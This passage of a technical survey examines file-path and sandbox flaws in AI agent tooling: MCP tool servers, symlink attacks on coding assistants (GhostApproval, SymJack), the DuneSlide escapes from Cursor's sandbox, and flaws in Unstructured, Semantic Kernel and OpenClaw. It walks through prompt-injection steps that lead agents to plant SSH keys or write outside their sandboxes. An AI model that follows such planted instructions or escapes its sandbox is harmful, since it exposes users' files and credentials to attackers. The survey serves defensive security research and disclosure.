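The first case shows that the tool can leak the file, and the second checks that the sandbox does not stop the leak only by breaking the tool. In 136 of the 150 instances, the researchers matched the exact text of the credential. They judged the other 14 on different evidence, such as a file that the tool had written. The unrepaired Git server passed all three cases for staging followed by a diff. The researchers did not run the test on the repository-creation flaw, and the evidence for it comes from reading the code.

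### Defective checks and missing checks

Of the 10,304 code findings, 61.6% fell under rules for defective or bypassable checks, such as comparing prefixes or filtering out particular strings, and 36.4% under the rule for missing checks. By these figures, developers more often wrote a flawed check on file access than omitted one.

Only 38 of the 150 confirmed instances, about a quarter, involved bypassing an explicit check in the code, well below the 61.6% figure for findings. That figure describes code that looks wrong, so it is not the share of real vulnerabilities that come from defective checks. Some of the findings behind it concern web addresses and may expose no local file. A quarter of the flagged repositories also supplied 52.5% of all findings, and the confirmed instances come from a selected group, so neither share is a good estimate for tool servers in general.

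In 144 of the 150 instances, a plain path traversal string was enough. The other six required the path to be embedded in a valid file, such as a Word document or a 3D model, because the tool would otherwise have rejected the input before opening anything. All six were among the 38 that bypassed a check. The filters may have inflated the proportion of instances that needed only a plain string, since they favoured tools with an argument that explicitly takes a path.

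Python and JavaScript developers appear to make different mistakes. Python code accounted for 42.6% of all findings but 53.8% of missing checks. Code for Node, the usual runtime for JavaScript servers, accounted for 54.3% of all findings and 57% to 63% of the findings under each rule for defective checks. Huang and colleagues attribute the higher Node share to the official MCP toolkit for TypeScript, which provides no containment function, so developers write their own. The difference is too small to establish that cause.

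### How far the survey's results reach

All 150 malicious calls failed inside the sandbox, but the study counted only candidates for which the sandbox blocked the credential and let the tool do its normal work. The 150 instances therefore don't measure how often sandboxes work. The test shows that isolation by the operating system can contain each of these attacks while allowing at least one normal call. It doesn't show that such isolation "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries", as Huang and colleagues write.

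The inferred boundaries are a more serious problem. If a developer intended a tool to read any file the user names, MCP-FSD might wrongly infer that it should read only its working directory. The tool would return the planted credential without the sandbox, and inside the sandbox it would read the harmless file but fail to read the credential. It would pass all three cases even though it did only what its developer intended. A boundary drawn too widely would hide a real flaw. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how accurate the inferred boundaries were.

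The researchers checked two of their automated classifiers against about 300 hand-labelled examples each. The classifier for tools whose file access exceeds their contract was right in 99.5% of the cases it flagged, and the one for defective checks in 95.3%. These figures cover only the classification of code, which doesn't show which files a tool was meant to use. Language models also sorted the servers and drafted the boundaries, and the researchers leave it to future work to fully study how accurate those steps were.

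The survey covers only part of the MCP ecosystem. Of the servers that started, 84% came from one registry, PulseMCP, and 97% used Node or Python. Trial starts succeeded for 86.3% of Python servers but only 11.9% of Rust servers, so the survey provides little information about servers that don't use Node or Python.

The survey did not measure how often prompt injection succeeds, because the researchers began testing at the tool call and assumed the agent would make it. They also looked mainly for disclosed text, which leaves out most harmful writes. In a separate trial, they made a server called mcp-architect write a file outside its storage directory, a flaw that a search for leaked text would miss. They did not look systematically for harmful combinations of tools, such as Cyata's combination of the Git and filesystem servers. Finding more of these would require testing servers together.

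The body of the paper describes 13 submitted findings, with fixes or CVE numbers still pending when the researchers stopped counting. The abstract makes the outcome sound more conclusive, stating that the disclosures "yielded 13 security advisories".

### Other counts of vulnerable tool servers

Public vulnerability records avoid the problem of inferred boundaries, because someone has already recognised each flaw as a mistake. The largest group in He and colleagues' dataset is command injection, with seven cases, and two of the five path traversals come from the Git server. But public records are far from complete. The dataset omits both flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server, although their CVE records appeared in July 2025, well within the period searched. Other flaws never receive a CVE number. Huang and colleagues reported one in the Memory MCP Server, a tool server that stores information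 for an agent, and the maintainers merged a fix without a CVE.

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) examined 222 Python repositories of tool servers, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub. Automated code analysis found at least one possible weakness in 191 of them (86.0%) and possible path traversal in 82. The researchers did not run the servers to confirm the findings. Missing authorisation was the most common type, at 30.4% of all findings, but it may not be a flaw in a server that only the user's own harness can reach. The 86.0% is not comparable with the 65.7% of analysed servers that MCP-FSD flagged, because Kumar and colleagues counted many kinds of weakness and MCP-FSD looked only at file access.

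Attackers can reach servers on the public internet without going through an agent. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, August 2026) reports that four scans in July confirmed 640 such servers. Padilla tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to the maintainers. Some were path traversals through the cursor, a marker that a client sends back to request the next page of a long list. Developers may not think of the cursor as a file name, but an attacker could send a path in its place.

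Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access through a login. Some of these required another credential, such as a fixed key, so not all 380 were open to anyone. The one scan that counted servers offering tools without requiring any credential found 106 out of 464. That is still a high proportion for programs that may read files or run commands.

Padilla worked alone and checked the 68 reported vulnerabilities by hand, but has not yet measured the error rate of the automated tests behind the broader counts. The set of servers also changed quickly, with 41.6% of those in the third scan gone three days later. The scans could not reach local servers, the kind that Huang and colleagues studied, and Padilla notes that these may make up most MCP deployments.

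## Symbolic links in six coding assistants

Anthropic's filesystem and Git servers are separate programs that a user adds to an agent, but coding assistants, which are agents that read and edit a developer's code, also have their own file tools. In February 2026, a researcher at the cloud security company Wiz tested one of these assistants on a symbolic link that led out of the project. The assistant followed the link and changed the target file without warning. Wiz then tested other leading products and found some form of the flaw in all six of the assistants it examined. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes the results.

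### How the attack works

The attacker prepares a repository with two entries. One is a symbolic link named `project_settings.json`, which looks like an ordinary settings file but points to a file in the developer's home directory. The other is a README that asks for a new line in `project_settings.json`. In Wiz's main demonstration, the link pointed to the file that lists the keys allowed to log in over SSH, a common protocol for remote login. The new line was the attacker's own key. The attack then takes four steps:

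1. The developer downloads the repository and asks the assistant to set up the workspace or follow the README.
2. The model reads the README and requests an edit to `project_settings.json`.
3. The edit tool opens the file by that name, and the operating system follows the link to the login file.
4. The tool writes the new line there, so the attacker can log in without a password.

The login works only if the computer runs an SSH service that the attacker can reach, as The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) points out. Wiz's second version needs no SSH service. Its link points to the developer's shell startup file, whose commands run whenever the developer opens a terminal. In both versions the attacker must know or guess where the developer's home directory is, because the link stores a fixed path.

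The model has to act on a stranger's text, but the developer has asked it to do so, and adding a line to a settings file is a normal part of setting up a project. A model trained to resist prompt injection may therefore detect little in the README that looks suspicious.

### Three separate failures

All six assistants followed the link out of the project. Following links is normal, and some projects have good reasons to use them, but the assistants should have checked that the link's canonical path was inside the project before writing through it.

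The approval prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and Google Antigravity also showed `project_settings.json` instead of the name of the file that would change. MITRE's catalogue lists this as a user interface that misrepresents critical information, separately from link following.

Wiz quotes a passage of Claude Code's reasoning that correctly identifies `project_settings.json` as a link to Claude's own settings file, and another that identifies the file as shell configuration. The approval prompt still named only `project_settings.json`. According to The Hacker News, the assistants base their prompts on the path in the tool call, so the user doesn't see what the model has worked out about the link. Wiz attributes the sentence about shell configuration, word for word, to both Claude Code and Augment, and one of the attributions may be a mistake. Wiz also reports that Amazon Q Developer's model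 identified the link correctly and went ahead with the write.

Amazon Q, Windsurf and Augment wrote to the disk before the user had approved anything. Amazon Q then offered an Undo button. Windsurf showed Accept and Reject buttons, which look like a request for permission but could only keep or reverse the change already made. Augment showed neither a prompt nor an Undo button.

Undoing a change is less safe than refusing it beforehand, because an attacker's key works as soon as it is in the login file. A command in the shell's startup file runs only when the developer next opens a terminal, so a quick Reject might prevent the damage, but the developer would need a reason to reject what looks like an ordinary edit.

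Augment also read files through links without asking. Wiz pointed a link at a file of fake Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials outside the project and asked whether the project contained any AWS keys. The assistant followed the link and reported that the project contained a hardcoded key. The credentials appeared only in the developer's own chat.

A vendor can fix one of these failures without fixing the others. If Windsurf waited for approval but still displayed the link's name, its users would see the same misleading prompt as Cursor's. Accurate prompts don't protect a user who lets the assistant apply edits automatically. Wiz advises vendors to resolve links before displaying a prompt, warn clearly when the real file is outside the workspace, and never write before the user agrees.

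Even when the prompt is correct, the link could change while the user decides, creating a check-to-use race. The harness must therefore ensure that it writes to the file it displayed, for example by resolving the path again just before the write and, if the result has changed, asking the user again.

### Vendors' responses and fixes

Wiz reported the flaw to the six vendors between 12 February and 5 March 2026. The table shows the status of each product according to Wiz, with two additions. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) gives the release date of Cursor 3.0, and Anthropic (2026) lists a later change in its release notes for Claude Code.

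| Product | Failure besides following the link | Vendor's response | CVE | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered Undo | Accepted | CVE-2026-12958 | Fixed on 27 May 2026 in language server 1.69.0 |
| Claude Code | Prompt showed the link's name | Rejected as outside the threat model | None | Recent versions warn about links; optional block on outside writes since 30 October 2026 |
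| Cursor | Prompt showed the link's name | Accepted | CVE-2026-50549 | Fixed in 3.0, released on 2 April 2026 |
| Google Antigravity | Prompt showed the link's name | Accepted | Pending in July 2026 | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Augment | Wrote without any prompt | Acknowledged the report | None | No fix by 8 July 2026 |
| Windsurf | Wrote first, then showed Accept and Reject | Acknowledged the report | None | No fix by 8 July 2026 |

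Wiz lists the last two fixes, for Augment and Windsurf, as "in progress", but its timeline shows little evidence of progress. Augment promised an update but had not sent one when Wiz published. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days to acknowledge the report and then sent nothing further. The Hacker News advises developers not to use either product on repositories they don't trust.

The language server in the Amazon row runs Amazon Q inside several code editors. It normally updates itself, and reloading the editor triggers the update. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) offers no workaround for anyone who can't upgrade. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists the symbolic-link flaw at 8.5 (High) on CVSS 4.0.

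### Does trusting a directory settle the matter?

Anthropic replied to Wiz on 15 February, a day after receiving the report, and closed it as "informative", the label it had first given to Cyata's report on the Git server. It argued that the attack was outside Claude Code's threat model, the set of attacks that the product is supposed to withstand. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a directory before a session starts there. In Wiz's scenario, the user had trusted a directory containing a malicious link and then approved the edit, so Anthropic considered the outcome the user's responsibility.

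This position has considerable merit. A developer who builds a stranger's project usually runs the stranger's code, which can do as much harm as any symbolic link. A coding assistant can't make such a project safe, but asking whether the developer trusts it gives them a chance to stop first.

Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. The user agreed to change a settings file inside the project, but the assistant changed a login file outside it. Wiz calls the disagreement a question of design philosophy and doesn't claim to have settled it.

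Wiz's argument about the approval prompt is stronger than Anthropic's. Claude Code asks users to approve edits even in a directory they have trusted, which would make little sense if trusting the directory meant approving everything done there afterward. The prompt lets users catch a harmful edit, but that is much harder when it shows the wrong file name. Anthropic's argument is stronger against a broader demand, which Wiz doesn't make, that an assistant should protect users from everything in a repository they have chosen to trust.

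Anthropic has acknowledged other flaws in Claude Code's handling of links. GitLab lists one, CVE-2026-25724, that let links bypass the user's deny rules, which name files that Claude Code must not touch. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.7. Another, described in an advisory that NixOS reproduces, affected versions before 2.1.64. A command inside Claude Code's sandbox could create a link that led out of the workspace, and Claude Code, which ran outside the sandbox, would then write through the link without asking the user. Acknowledging both flaws is consistent with the position Anthropic took with Wiz, that an approved edit is the user's decision, because the user had approved neither kind of access.

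Wiz also points out that most of the vendors, including AWS, Google and Cursor, treated its finding as a vulnerability. The AWS and Cursor responses are weaker support for Wiz's view, because Amazon Q wrote to the file before the user could decide, and the CVE record for Cursor describes a write without approval. Neither vendor had to judge an edit that the user had approved. Google's fix for Antigravity is the clearest precedent for Wiz's view. Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek reports in *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, although Wiz rated the Antigravity flaw Critical, its highest rating.

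A second flaw in the AWS bulletin concerns trust more directly. Before version 1.65.0, the language server could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files once the user had agreed to trust the workspace. AWS assigned the flaw CVE-2026-12957 and fixed it even though the attack required that trust, so AWS evidently did not regard trusting a workspace as permission to run whatever the project contained.

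In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI described SymJack, a similar attack in which the assistant asks to copy a harmless-looking file, such as a video, and the copy overwrites the assistant's own configuration through a symbolic link. The attacker's code runs when the assistant next starts. Dr. Web's *SymJack* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Grok Build, OpenAI's Codex and Google's command-line assistants. It also worked on the automated machines that build and test proposed code changes. Some of these machines trust their workspace by default, so a stranger who proposes a change could start the attack without anyone clicking anything. Anthropic's argument doesn't apply there, because it depends on a person having made two choices.

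### When Claude Code's warning appeared

Wiz found that Claude Code versions 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic at first declined to say whether this was related to the report. On 7 July, the day before publication, it told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report arrived. Anthropic said that an internal review had prompted the change and that its earlier refusal to comment was an automatic reply.

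Wiz's table, however, lists Claude Code 2.1.42, which should have included the warning if 2.1.32 already did. Yet the prompt in Wiz's demonstration contained no warning. Wiz may have tested an older version than its table lists, or the early warning may not have covered the links that Wiz used. Wiz published Anthropic's statement without resolving the discrepancy. SecurityWeek repeats Anthropic's claim that its protections came before the report, while ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* says that the warning arrived around the time Wiz revealed its findings.

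Anthropic has since tightened related behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), Claude Code now asks before it writes files that can run code, even in a mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically. The setting of 30 October makes its file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working directories, whatever the user has approved. It will stop a GhostApproval attack only if Claude Code applies it to the canonical path, which the release note doesn't specify. The setting doesn't cover terminal commands. On 9 November Anthropic extended its path checks for copy and move commands to those that call the program by its full path, which matters for attacks like SymJack.

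### DuneSlide: two ways out of Cursor's sandbox

A week before Wiz published, Itay Ravia of Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, described two flaws in Cursor under the name DuneSlide. From version 2, Cursor ran the model's terminal commands without asking the user, inside a sandbox that limited where each command could write. This was meant to spare users a long series of approval requests, which people tend to accept without reading.

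Both flaws lay in how Cursor decided which paths were safe. The operating system enforced the sandbox's limits, but Cursor's own code set them and decided when the separate file-writing tool could work without approval. If that code accepted an unsafe path, the protection no longer applied to that path.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-50548, concerned the working directory, the directory in which a command runs. Cursor's sandbox let each command write inside this directory, which was normally the top of the project. But the model could set a different working directory through an optional argument to the terminal tool, and Cursor permitted writes there without checking that the directory was part of the project. An attacker who could influence the model's tool call could therefore choose where the sandbox permitted writes, without needing a symbolic link. The CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox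 escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) classifies the flaw as path traversal.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-50549, does require a link. Before writing a file, Cursor worked out the canonical path and checked that it was inside the workspace. CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) describes what happened when it couldn't do so:

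1. The agent, following an attacker's instructions, creates a link inside the workspace that points to a file outside it.
2. The agent asks to write to the link, and Cursor tries to find the canonical path. The attempt fails because the target doesn't exist or because Cursor lacks permission to read part of the path.
3. Cursor falls back to the link's own path, which is inside the workspace, and so accepts the write without asking the user.
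4. The operating system follows the link, and the data ends up outside the workspace.

The missing read permission in step 2 doesn't prevent the write in step 4, because reading and writing are separate permissions. The error handler in Anthropic's filesystem server had contained much the same mistake. Both programs treated a path as safe when they couldn't determine where it led. A safer check would refuse the write or ask the user.

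Either flaw let an attacker replace the helper program that Cursor used to sandbox commands. Later commands ran with all of the user's permissions. The sandbox depended on a file that the user's account could change, so one write outside the workspace could disable it. Ravia also lists shell startup files and macOS Launch Agents as possible targets.

The attacker's instructions could arrive in a web search result or in data from a legitimate tool server. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click", although the user must type a request that leads the agent to the attacker's text. The model must then carry out several steps in order, and Ravia doesn't report how often it did so. He explains that ordinary programs seldom face such attacks because a remote attacker normally can't choose a program's working directory or create links on someone else's computer. An agent can do both, and an attacker can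 use prompt injection to ask it to.

### Why Cursor first rejected the reports

Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026, and Cursor rejected them four days later. According to Ravia, Cursor said that its threat model didn't cover the misuse of MCP servers, even standard integrations such as the one for Linear, a project-tracking service. This reasoning did not fit how the bugs worked. Linear's server could work correctly and still deliver a stranger's comment, and the same instructions could also arrive in a web page, with no MCP server involved.

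Because the flaws were severe, Cato took the reports directly to Cursor's security team on 26 February, and the team reopened them. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws, although Cursor did not confirm the fix for the link flaw until 1 June. The CVE records followed on 25 June. Ravia scores both flaws 9.8, while the record for the link flaw lists 9.3 on CVSS 4.0, and both scores are rated Critical.

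Cursor and Anthropic both appealed to a threat model. Anthropic's excluded harm from a directory the user had trusted and an edit the user had approved. Cursor's excluded a source of untrusted input, even though the attack didn't require the user's approval. Cursor's position was harder to defend because it had built the sandbox to let commands run safely unsupervised.

### One CVE number in two reports

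CVE-2026-50549 appears in both Wiz's report and Cato's. According to The Hacker News, Cursor's advisory credits both companies. Cato reported its findings to Cursor on 19 February and Wiz on 27 February, both more than a month before version 3.0.

Wiz and Cato describe different events. In Wiz's report, the link comes with the repository, Cursor displays the proposed edit under the link's name, and the user clicks Accept. In Cato's report, the agent creates the link and Cursor writes through it without asking the user. The CVE record describes only Cato's version and doesn't mention a misleading display.

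They may still share a cause. Cursor sometimes fell back to a link's own path, including when the link pointed to a missing file, and many developers have no SSH login file until they first need one. Fixing the fallback could therefore also stop Wiz's attack, but neither company says whether its test involved a missing file. Wiz lists version 3.0 as the fix for its finding, while the CVE record supports only the narrower conclusion that Cursor 3.0 no longer accepts a path it has failed to resolve.

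Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0, released in April. Wiz's timeline dates the fix to 5 June, but that was the day the CVE number was assigned, so the date probably refers to the announcement.

### Evidence of real attacks

The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval against real victims, and the US agency CISA recorded no exploitation of Cursor's link flaw on the day the flaw's CVE record appeared. Such an attack would be easy to miss because Git lists changed files inside the project, and the attack changes a file outside it. The developer would have to check the login and startup files separately.

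Attackers have already used repositories to target coding assistants by means other than symbolic links. The Hacker News reported that in June 2026 a worm called Miasma placed configuration files for AI agents in a Microsoft Azure repository. The worm's code ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response.

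## File names inside documents and downloads: Unstructured and Semantic Kernel

Many agents work with PDFs, slides and emails, which a program must first convert to text. Some of these documents contain other files, and whoever made the document chose those files' names. If the converter uses one of these names when it saves a file, a stranger can decide where on the disk the file goes.

### From document to text

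The company Unstructured publishes an open-source Python library that does this conversion. The library breaks a document into elements such as titles, paragraphs and list items, a step Unstructured calls partitioning. According to its documentation page *Partitioning*, the library handles about twenty kinds of document. A general function detects a file's type and passes the file to the function for that type.

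According to *DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026), a report for the security company Cyera, the application then usually splits the text into short passages, represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers, and stores the results in a database. When a user later asks a question, the application looks up the most relevant passages and gives them to the model. The conversion to text may therefore happen long before the model reads anything.

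An email with attachments is a container, a file that holds other files, like a ZIP archive. Microsoft's email program Outlook saves messages in the `.msg` container format. Microsoft's *2.2.2 Attachment Object Storage*, part of the format's specification, requires each attachment to have its own numbered storage area inside the message file. This area also holds the attachment's properties, including its original name. A converter can tell the attachments apart by number, so it doesn't need their original names to save them.

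### How an attachment's name became a path

Unstructured's function for `.msg` files did use the original name. When an application asked it to include attachments, the function worked as follows:

1. It extracted the text of the message, along with the sender and recipients.
2. For each attachment, it built a path by adding the attachment's original name to the path of a temporary directory.
3. It wrote the attachment's contents to that path.
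4. It passed the saved file to the general function, which worked out the file's type and extracted its text.

Attias found that the function did not check the name in step 2. If the name contained "..", step 3 could create or overwrite a file outside the temporary directory. Whoever made the message controlled the file's location and contents. OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026), which reproduces Unstructured's advisory, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-64712 with a score of 9.8 (Critical).

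As with other parser bugs, the attacker doesn't have to deceive the model, because the library writes the file before it extracts the attachment's text. If an agent indexes a shared mailbox overnight, this can happen without any tool call for a user to approve.

Attias writes that a flaw of this kind "almost always leads to code execution". As in the attacks on Anthropic's filesystem server, the attacker can overwrite a file that the operating system runs automatically. The advisory also lists installed Python packages as possible targets. The damage still depends on the permissions of the process. Attias's main example replaces the administrator account's SSH login file, which works only if the library runs with administrator rights. The attacker would gain much less if the library ran under an ordinary account in a container that holds little else.

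### The fix on a harmless name

Unstructured's fix cleans the attachment's name before building the path. It converts backslashes to forward slashes, removes control characters, and keeps only what follows the last slash. If the result is empty, `.`, or `..`, the code uses the name `unknown`.

Suppose the library runs on Linux and its temporary directory is `/tmp/mail-1`. The table shows the effect on some invented file names for a lunch menu.

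| Name in the message | Path before the fix | Path after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| `menu.txt` | `/tmp/mail-1/menu.txt` | `/tmp/mail-1/menu.txt` |
| `../menu.txt` | `/tmp/menu.txt` | `/tmp/mail-1/menu.txt` |
| `..\menu.txt` | `/tmp/mail-1/..\menu.txt` | `/tmp/mail-1/menu.txt` |
| `..` | `/tmp` | `/tmp/mail-1/unknown` |

Given the name in the second row, the old code would have saved the menu one directory too high. The third name was harmless on Linux, where a backslash is an ordinary character, but on Windows it would have had the same effect as the second.

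This repair is simpler than the containment checks in Anthropic's filesystem server. Users keep their files in many directories, so that server has to accept whole paths and check whether each is allowed. An email converter needs only a file name, so it can remove any directories from the one the sender supplied. It could also generate its own name, keeping at most the sender's extension, such as `.txt`, to help identify the file's type.

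The advisory and the CVE record mention only `.msg` files, but Unstructured described `.eml` files, another common email format, as vulnerable too and fixed its code for both in the same way. An administrator who followed the advisory's workaround and switched off attachments only for `.msg` files may have remained exposed through `.eml` files.

### Who was exposed

The flaw affects only applications that process attachments, which the library does when a developer sets the `process_attachments` option. According to the documentation, this processing is optional, and the general function calls the functions for each file type with their default settings. An application that uses only the general function should therefore be safe from this flaw.

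This makes Cyera's usage figures hard to interpret. Attias states that the library has more than 4 million downloads a month and that 87% of Fortune 1000 companies rely on it, but does not estimate how many process attachments from strangers. He is right that the library can be hard to find inside other software. LangChain, a framework for building agents, has an email loader that calls Unstructured and offers the same attachment option. Attias counts about 10,000 files on GitHub that use Unstructured directly and about 100,000 that use LangChain's collection of document loaders. The second number is a poor measure of exposure because the collection includes loaders for many other sources.

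The sources also differ on which versions had the flaw. OSV lists every release up to 0.18.17, while Aikido (2025), a security company's vulnerability database, lists only 0.14.5 to 0.18.15. Unstructured switched to a new parser for Outlook messages in June 2024, around the release of version 0.14.5, which may explain why Aikido's range begins there. Both list 0.18.18 as the fixed version.

Attias reported the flaw on 29 October 2025, and Unstructured released a fixed version nine days later. The company held back the CVE record for 88 days so that large customers who ran the software on their own machines could upgrade first. Attias was concerned about the other users, so on 1 February 2026 he told Unstructured that he would publish within a week. The record appeared two days later.

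The delay probably did more harm than good. The library is open source, and anyone could read in the title of the code change that it prevented path traversal through attachment names. Aikido had listed the flaw by 14 November. An attacker who followed changes to popular libraries could have learned of the flaw that month, while a small company that relied on CVE records would not have learned of it until February.

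### Names inside archives

Archives have the same problem on a larger scale, because a single archive can contain thousands of file names. An agent may unpack one when it installs a plugin, opens a dataset or reads a folder that a user uploaded. Suppose the agent downloads `recipes.tar` into a directory where it is allowed to write. A containment check on the archive's path will correctly pass, but it can't stop a Zip Slip attack, which relies on the entries inside. The extracting program has to check every entry.

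Checking names is still not enough if the archive contains links. One entry can be a symbolic link called `photos` that points to another directory, and a later entry can be called `photos/soup.jpg`. Both names look harmless, but a program that unpacks them in order may follow the link and write the picture to the other directory. Resolving every path before unpacking doesn't reveal this, because the link isn't on the disk yet. The program has to check where each link points or refuse all links.

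OSV's *GHSA-9q28-ghcr-c4x3* describes a similar flaw in PraisonAI, another framework for building agents. A function meant to extract archives safely went through the entries one by one but did not check where links pointed. The advisory lists version 4.6.35, which was current when the researcher reported the flaw, as affected.

Developers can leave much of this work to a standard library. According to Unstructured's *Releases*, in June 2024 the company began using a filter built into Python to guard against malicious `.tar.gz` files when unpacking them, but only on Python 3.12 and later. The same release added the new Outlook parser. Unstructured fixed its handling of email attachments about 17 months later. Developers may be less likely to think of an email as a container than an archive.

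### Semantic Kernel: a path chosen by the model

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Its SessionsPythonPlugin component lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox on Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, so code there can't access files on the host, the machine that runs the agent. Two helper functions move files between the sandbox and the host. They have to run on the host, with the agent's permissions.

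Microsoft (2026) explains how this arrangement failed in CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in the framework's version for .NET, the company's programming platform. A developer had accidentally marked the download function, `DownloadFileAsync`, as a tool, so the framework included it and a description of its arguments in the list of tools it sent to the model. The function did not check one argument, `localFilePath`, which set where on the host it would save the file. The model could therefore choose any location that the agent's account could write to.

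A function outside the sandbox wrote files to whatever path the model supplied. Microsoft calls the result a sandbox escape, although code inside the sandbox remained confined.

An attacker needed a successful prompt injection, although an ordinary user of a hosted agent might have been able to type the request directly. Microsoft writes that a single prompt was enough but doesn't report how often models complied.

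In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so an attacker could use prompt injection to copy private files into the sandbox. The attacker would then need another step to get the files out.

### Microsoft's repair

Microsoft removed the annotation that exposed the download function as a tool, so the model can no longer call it and a prompt injection can no longer set its path. This is a stronger fix than a better path check, because an agent's developer can set the download location in advance and the model rarely needs to choose it.

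Microsoft also added a path check for developers whose own code calls the function. The check works out the full path with .NET's `Path.GetFullPath` and compares it with a list of allowed directories. `Path.GetFullPath` removes ".." but does not follow symbolic links, so a link inside an allowed directory could still lead outside it unless the code examines links separately.

Miggo's *CVE-2026-25592*, an entry in the security company's database, explains that developers must opt in to uploads by changing a setting whose name includes "Dangerous" and listing the permitted directories. Microsoft describes the new upload protections as "opt-in", which could be misread to mean that developers have to switch the protections on.

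NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026) recommends a function invocation filter for anyone who could not upgrade. This filter is code that the framework runs around each tool call, and it can check `localFilePath` against a list of approved locations before the file transfer starts.

The .NET fix is in version 1.71.0. NVD and GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026) both list that version but name different packages, `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core` and `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core`, so developers should update both. Microsoft's instructions for checking whether an agent is vulnerable cover only .NET, although the same article says the Python version had the upload flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected, but Python users should install at least 1.39.4, which also fixes a separate flaw that let attackers run code through a search tool.

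### Who chooses the path

| | Unstructured | Semantic Kernel's download function |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the path | Whoever made the message, through an attachment's name | The model, through a tool argument |
| What the attacker must control | One file that the application converts | Text that the model follows |
| What the application must use | Attachment processing | SessionsPythonPlugin on .NET |
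| Where the check belongs | In the converter, before it saves the attachment | In the choice of tools offered to the model, and in the download function |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The scores are surprising because the Semantic Kernel flaw is harder to exploit. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) rates it 9.9, assuming that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Without that assumption, and with the other ratings unchanged, the score would be 8.8. Both scores are also based on low attack complexity, and CVSS doesn't separately measure the chance that a model will ignore a planted instruction.

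CISA's assessments reflect the difference better. The agency judged that attackers could automate exploitation of the Unstructured flaw (MITRE, *CVE-2025-64712*) but not the Semantic Kernel flaw (MITRE, *CVE-2026-25592*). It knew of no exploitation of either flaw, but it made both assessments within days of the CVE records' publication in February 2026.

Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool argument that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Following that rule would have prevented the Semantic Kernel flaw, but the rule doesn't cover Unstructured's. If an agent had a tool for converting emails, a filter on its calls would check only the path of the message, such as `inbox/lunch.msg`. The dangerous name is inside that file, and only the converter reads it before writing to disk.

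## OpenClaw's blocked directories and the sandbox they were meant to protect

Running a tool in a sandbox can protect the user's files even if the tool has a bug, but someone has to decide which files the sandbox contains. OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, checks the directories that its users add to the sandbox. Until June 2026, that check refused a directory of login keys but accepted the directory that contained it.

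### OpenClaw and its sandbox

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that takes messages from chat services such as WhatsApp, Slack and iMessage and acts on the user's computer. It first appeared in late 2025 as Clawdbot. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 developers were using it by February. In May, Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) cited two counts of OpenClaw servers on the public internet, about 65,000 from the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 from its rival ZoomEye. Neither count shows how many of the servers used a sandbox.

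OpenClaw's harness, the Gateway, runs on the host machine. The tools run there too unless the operator turns on the sandbox, which is off by default according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. The operator can sandbox every session or only those other than the main one, such as group chats. Sandboxed tools normally run in a Docker container. By default, the container has no network access, and its tools access a separate workspace instead of the user's own files.

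An operator can give the tools access to more files by adding a bind mount, which makes a directory on the host visible inside the container. Each mount specifies the host directory, its path in the container, and whether the tools may write to it. Suppose Ana mounts `/home/ana/project` at `/work`. A tool that opens `/work/README.md` gets the real file on her disk, but no path in the container leads to her private notes, which are one directory up. Even a symbolic link in the project that points to the notes, such as `latest`, does not work, because the operating system looks for the target among the container's own files.

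### The missing half of the test

Before version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw passed dangerous bind mounts to Docker without checking them. OSV's *GHSA-w235-x559-36mg* (2026) lists this as a container escape with a score of 7.7. The developers responded by blocking a list of paths that included system directories, such as `/etc`, and Docker's socket, a special file through which programs control Docker. A tool that can use the socket can make Docker start another container with the whole disk mounted. The developers later added paths in the user's home directory that often hold credentials, such as `.ssh`, `.aws` and `.gnupg`.

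The flaw GHSA-575v-8hfq-m3mc was in the comparison with this list. As the researcher Chinmohan Nayak explained to The Hacker News, OpenClaw tested whether the requested directory was under a blocked path but not whether a blocked path was under the requested directory. Ana's home directory shows the difference:

```
/home/
└── ana/
    ├── .ssh/          (blocked)
    │   └── config
    └── project/
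```

| Requested mount | At or below `.ssh`? | Above `.ssh`? | Flawed check | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/.ssh/config` | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| `/home/ana/.ssh` | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
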